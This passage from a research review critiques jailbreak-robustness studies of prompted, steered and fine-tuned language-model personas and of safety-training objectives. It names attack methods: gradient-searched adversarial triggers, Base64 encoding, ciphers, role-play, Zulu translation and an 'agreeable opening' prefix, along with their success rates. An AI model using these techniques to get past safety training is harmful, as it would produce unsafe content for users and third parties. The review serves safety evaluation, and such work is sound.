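There is some evidence against that explanation. They remark that Llama and Qwen exaggerated their traits more than Gemma did when prompted, and an exaggerated persona is unlikely to be weak. But this remark is an impression and doesn't compare the prompted versions with the trained ones.

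The attack instructions are a bigger problem because they require different behavior from the two models. Three of the eight tell the model to respond as itself or in its normal manner, for example "in the way you would normally". The persona is now the trained model's normal manner, so that model can obey by staying in character, while the prompted model can obey only by dropping the persona. Three others directly request a neutral style or the style of a standard assistant, which is a fairer test, but the published score averages all eight instructions.

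Maiya and colleagues were asking whether training changes a model's default character, and the appeals to identity suit that question. They are less useful for predicting refusal behavior. In this test, a model fails if it drops its prompted persona and reverts to the ordinary assistant, but when a jailbreak gets past a safety prompt, the ordinary assistant may still refuse because of its earlier training. The result is therefore decent evidence that trained personas survive instructions to drop them better than prompted ones do, but weak evidence about jailbreaks.

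### Equal steering settings, unequal strength

In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how personas change a model's answers to about 380 harmful requests. They built 25 personas from the Big Five personality traits and gave them to four models, by system prompt and by steering. They added no jailbreak, so the persona was the only attack. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model with a given persona answered unsafely.

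| Model | Neutral persona, prompted | Other personas, prompted | Other personas, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 3.5% |

They conclude that Llama is more vulnerable to steering and the other three models to prompting. They also suggest that the safety mechanisms of Gemma and the larger Qwen withstand steering. But they steered all four models with the same coefficient, 1.0. On Gemma, the 24 steered personas had rates between 9.5% and 11.7%, with an average almost exactly equal to the neutral persona's rate. A vector too small to affect the model would produce the same figures.

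The other persona study makes this explanation likely. Maiya and colleagues adjusted the steering coefficients by hand until the three models gave similar replies, which took 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They built their vectors differently and used a smaller Gemma, so the value of 525 doesn't apply here. But their coefficients for Llama and Gemma differed 750-fold under one method, so a coefficient of 1.0 is unlikely to steer both models equally strongly.

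On Llama, Li and colleagues tried to match the strength of steering to that of prompting. They collected replies to 50 everyday prompts and had a judge model rate each reply on the five traits, from −2 to 2. They then tested five steering coefficients to find the one that brought the steered personas closest to the prompted ones, averaged over three personas. The best was 1.0, which they had already been using.

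| Persona on Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe answers, prompted | Unsafe answers, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious and agreeable | 3.8% | 81.8% |
| Careless | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Combined "dark" traits | 31.3% | 66.3% |
| Neutral | 3.3% | 3.8% |

The most striking result, for the conscientious persona, holds up at least for Llama, even though that persona had the loosest match between the two methods. Its ratings differed by 0.41 between them, compared with 0.12 for the careless persona and 0.13 for the dark one. The difference was smaller at a coefficient of 0.75, so if steering strengthens a persona steadily, 1.0 was too high. But a 0.41 difference in ratings seems unlikely to explain a 78-point difference in unsafe answers. The steered conscientious persona also gave at least as many unsafe answers as the careless one at every coefficient from 0.25 to 2.0.

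The paper's broader claim, that steering reverses the ranking of personas on Llama, has less support. Across 24 personas, the rank correlation between prompted and steered rates was only −0.37 (p = 0.074). The reported correlation at low coefficients was −0.90 (p = 0.037), but that test used five personas. Of the 120 possible orderings of five personas, 10 give a correlation at least that strong in either direction, so the exact p-value is 0.083.

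Which method looks more dangerous also depends on the coefficient. Averaged over those five personas, the steered Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.3% at a coefficient of 0.25, which is below the rate for prompting, to 70.2% at 2.0, which is far above it.

One of Li and colleagues' control conditions may have gone wrong. To check whether sample conversations make a model safer by themselves, they filled all 25 persona slots with neutral samples and no persona. The slots should then have differed only by chance, yet the attack success rate was 9.1% in the careless persona's slot and 0.6% in the conscientious persona's. They suggest that neutral samples carry hidden personality signals, but it seems more likely that some persona text was still in the prompts.

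For jailbreak comparisons, the matched test on Llama mainly shows that matching two models on tone, helpfulness or another convenient behaviour doesn't ensure that they refuse at similar rates. The prompted and steered versions of the conscientious persona sounded roughly alike on everyday prompts, but one gave safe replies to 96% of harmful requests and the other to 18%.

### Similar refusals, different resistance

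Models with similar refusal rates can also differ greatly under attack. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, by Meade, Patel and Reddy, compares open models safety-trained by preference optimisation (reinforcement learning or DPO) with models that had only supervised fine-tuning. Its main attack uses the model's gradients to search for a trigger, a 20-token string that makes the model answer when added to a harmful request. The paper reports the resilience gap, counting negative values as zero.

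On five sets of plain harmful requests, three of the fine-tuned models looked almost as safe as the preference-optimised ones. After only 100 search steps of the attack, the fine-tuned models' ASR had risen by 40 points or more, while that of two preference-optimised models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B, had not risen.

For Llama 2 Chat, it is hard to rule out that a hidden difference in baselines explains this. Suppose a fine-tuned model goes from answering 2% of requests to answering 42%, a latent shift of about 1.85. A second model could receive the same shift and stay below 2% only if it had answered fewer than one plain request in 20,000. Four of the five request sets contain 418 requests in total, and refusing all of them would show only that a model answers fewer than about 1% of plain requests.

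Comparing Starling with DistilLlama2, one of the fine-tuned models, is a better test. Averaged over the five sets, DistilLlama2 gave slightly fewer harmful answers to plain requests, but it lost at least 40 points under the attack, while Starling lost none. Starling ended up much safer, and this reversal holds on any scale. It is good evidence that you can't tell from a model's baseline refusal rate how well its refusals withstand this attack. The test is small, with 25 requests and three triggers per model, but 40 points is still ten requests out of 25. Because the two models come from different families, the comparison can't show what made Starling more resistant.

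DistilLlama2 is also relevant to training a system prompt into a model's weights. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on Llama 2 Chat's replies to see whether the copy would share the original's resistance to jailbreaks. The copy kept most of the original's refusals but little of that resistance. A model distilled from a prompted one could likewise refuse the same plain requests but lose some of the prompted model's resistance to attack. Training the distilled model on its own replies might avoid this loss, but a team should test for it.

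Meade and colleagues also suggest that preference optimisation may make models robust, but their evidence for this is much weaker. In the only pair that isolates the training objective, they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset twice, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO, and the search broke both versions equally fast. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work properly. That is possible, but the larger preference-optimised models differ from the fine-tuned ones in much more than the objective. Several had extensive human red-teaming, in which people look for attacks that work so that developers can train against them. All five request sets also contained only harmful requests, so the more robust models may just have refused more requests of every kind.

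### When the "no attack" condition contains an attack

*A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on seven open models, using AdvBench's 520 requests. In each of two pairs of models based on Mistral 7B, one model had supervised fine-tuning and the other had DPO. One of the attacks encodes the request in Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits.

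| Model | Training | Harmful answers, not encoded | Harmful answers, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr SFT | Supervised | 80.4% | 96.2% |
| Zephyr DPO | Supervised, then DPO | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Mistral Constitutional AI | Supervised | 22.9% | 85.2% |
| Mistral Anthropic | DPO | 14% | 8% |

The Zephyr pair shows why the baseline column is necessary. In the last column, DPO has an 84-point advantage under attack, but 60 points of that gap were already present on unencoded requests.

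The other pair is more informative because its baselines are closer. Encoding raised the supervised model's rate by 62 points and lowered the DPO model's by 6. If the supervised model had started at 14% and received the same latent shift, it would still have ended at about 76%, so the baselines explain little of the difference. Under a different attack, a message styled as emotional blackmail, the two models scored 17% and 15%, so the large gap is specific to some attacks.

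In both columns of this table, Machado and colleagues also told the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here is a" if it knew the answer. Asking for an agreeable opening is itself a well-known jailbreak, so the baselines are not refusal rates for plain requests. Without that instruction, Base64 succeeded on none of the requests to either supervised model in the table and on fewer than 1% of those to the DPO models. The experiment therefore mostly measured how the models respond to a request for an agreeable opening.

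The results are also inconsistent. An attack that tries 100 scrambled versions of each request succeeded against Zephyr DPO 34% of the time in one table but 85% in another that lists the same settings. The same attack appears to lower Mistral Anthropic's rate of harmful answers from 89% to 34%, which is hard to believe because the attack keeps the most harmful of its 100 replies. For five of the six models with results, two different attacks have identical figures both with and without a safety prompt, including the p-values, which looks like a copying error. The differences between training methods may be real, but their reported sizes are unreliable.

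That safety prompt is the closest this experiment comes to a system-prompted model. It asks for a cautious, helpful and harmless assistant without telling the model to refuse anything. Under the Base64 attack, adding it lowered Llama 3's ASR from 6.5% to 1.5% and raised Zephyr SFT's from 92.9% to 96.2%. Changing the training method affected ASR far more, but it isn't fair to compare a mild three-sentence prompt with a full training run. The comparisons with and without the prompt all include an attack, so they don't show how much it changed the models' baselines.

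### The same data can leave models with different strengths

Training every model on the same data can make a comparison fairer. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmless tasks in maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using six training objectives. The models could already refuse, so the experiment measured how well refusals survive further training. After each run, the researchers tried five simple jailbreaks, such as role-play and translation into Zulu.

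They report that the objective hardly mattered for safety in short runs but mattered a lot in long ones. In long runs, supervised fine-tuning and DPO left models the most vulnerable. The least vulnerable had been trained with ORPO, which combines a supervised loss with a preference between good and bad answers. The averages they publish for Llama 3.1 8B tell a different story. These are the figures for training on maths problems, averaged over short and long runs:

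| Objective | Mean ASR, maths training |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 6.8% ± 1.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% ± 1.2 |
| DPO | 9.1% ± 1.3 |
| Conditional fine-tuning (labels requests with a control tag) | 9.5% ± 1.4 |
| Inoculation prompting (asks openly for bad behaviour in some training prompts) | 10.1% ± 1.4 |
| KL regularisation (penalises drift from the original model) | 11.5% ± 1.6 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning and DPO were consistently more vulnerable across subjects, but here only ORPO did better than those two. In the other three subjects, all six objectives fell within 1.6 points of each other, with margins of error of 1.7 to 1.9 points. There could be a real divergence in the long runs that doesn't show in the averages, but then the objectives that looked better in the long runs must have looked worse in the short runs, where Vennemeyer and colleagues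 report little difference.

The training data were also not fully equal, because the rejected answers used for DPO and ORPO included unsafe ones and supervised fine-tuning had no such examples. Training on unsafe answers marked as bad may explain ORPO's advantage, although DPO also used them and did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

Equal amounts of training also produced models with different maths ability. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the test problems and had an ASR of 8.7%, while the model trained with inoculation prompting solved 73.5% and had an ASR of 9.3%. The ORPO model may have kept slightly more of its refusals because the training changed it less. Vennemeyer and colleagues partly address this by plotting ASR against task accuracy across all training lengths, which is fairer than comparing models after the same number of tokens. They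 also plot the rate of harmful answers without a jailbreak, but they don't subtract it from their main results, so readers can't easily tell whether an objective weakened resistance to attack or just lowered the baseline refusal rate.

Another 2026 experiment started from base models, which removes the effect of earlier safety training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on the same mix of 16,000 general and 4,000 safety examples. They made three versions of each model, using supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning, and ORPO. For Llama and Gemma, plain supervised fine-tuning left the models especially vulnerable to role-play and similar framings. All three versions of Qwen resisted those framings but were vulnerable to requests written in a simple cipher or without vowels. A comparison that used only one kind of attack would have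 ranked the methods differently depending on the base model.

The researchers included plain requests as a baseline, but with only 60 requests per condition, the measured rates are imprecise. The three Llama versions scored 35.5%, 31.5% and 28.5% on part of a general-knowledge test, so they differed in ability before any attack. The researchers argue that the models are vulnerable to framings because their refusals depend heavily on attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. But in their own analysis, refusals in the supervised Gemma model were spread evenly across its components, which doesn't fit that explanation.

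The effect of more training can also be mistaken for the effect of a different kind of training. Maiya and colleagues tested their introspection stage by having the trained model continue a conversation that began with an ordinary reply from the original model. They scored how well the classifier still recognised the persona, from 0 to 1. With introspection, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. They attribute the gains to the introspective texts. But the first stage used about 6 million tokens and introspection added about 8 million, so the better models had more than twice as much training towards the same persona. A control trained on 8 million more tokens of first-stage data would show whether the content of the texts mattered.

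Fraser and colleagues found differences between random seeds, so even identical data, objectives and settings don't guarantee equal strength. Equal training data helps by removing one explanation for a difference, but a team still has to measure the refusal rates of the finished models.

### The studies side by side

| Study | What it compares | Same underlying model? | Unattacked baseline? | Strength matched? | Attacks and scoring equal? | What survives |
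|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | Prompted, steered and trained personas | Yes | No score for each method | No; steering adjusted by hand | Same words, but some favour trained models | Trained personas last longer when users tell the model to drop them |
| Li and colleagues | Prompted and steered personas | Yes | Yes, a neutral persona | Persona expression only, on Llama only | Same requests and judge; no jailbreak | On Llama, steering makes one persona far more dangerous than prompting does |
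| Meade and colleagues | Supervised and preference-optimised models | In a few pairs | Yes, and subtracted | No, though some refusal rates are close | Yes | Similar refusal rates can hide very different resistance |
| Machado and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | In two Mistral pairs | Only with an instruction to open agreeably | No | Same attacks, but inconsistent results | Some supervised models may be much weaker under some attacks |
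| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Six objectives on harmless data | Yes | Plotted but not subtracted | No; equal training tokens | Yes | ORPO may preserve refusals better after maths training |

Several of these gaps would take little work to close. Maiya and colleagues could keep 100 of their 500 prompts out of the classifier's training data and use them to score each persona without an attack. They could also report results for the eight instructions separately. Li and colleagues could repeat their 50-prompt calibration on Gemma and Qwen to show whether the steering had any effect there. Machado and colleagues could run AdvBench with neither an attack nor the instruction to open agreeably, which would take 520 replies per model. Meade and colleagues would need a set of harmless requests that look harmful to check whether Starling resists attacks or just refuses more requests of every kind.
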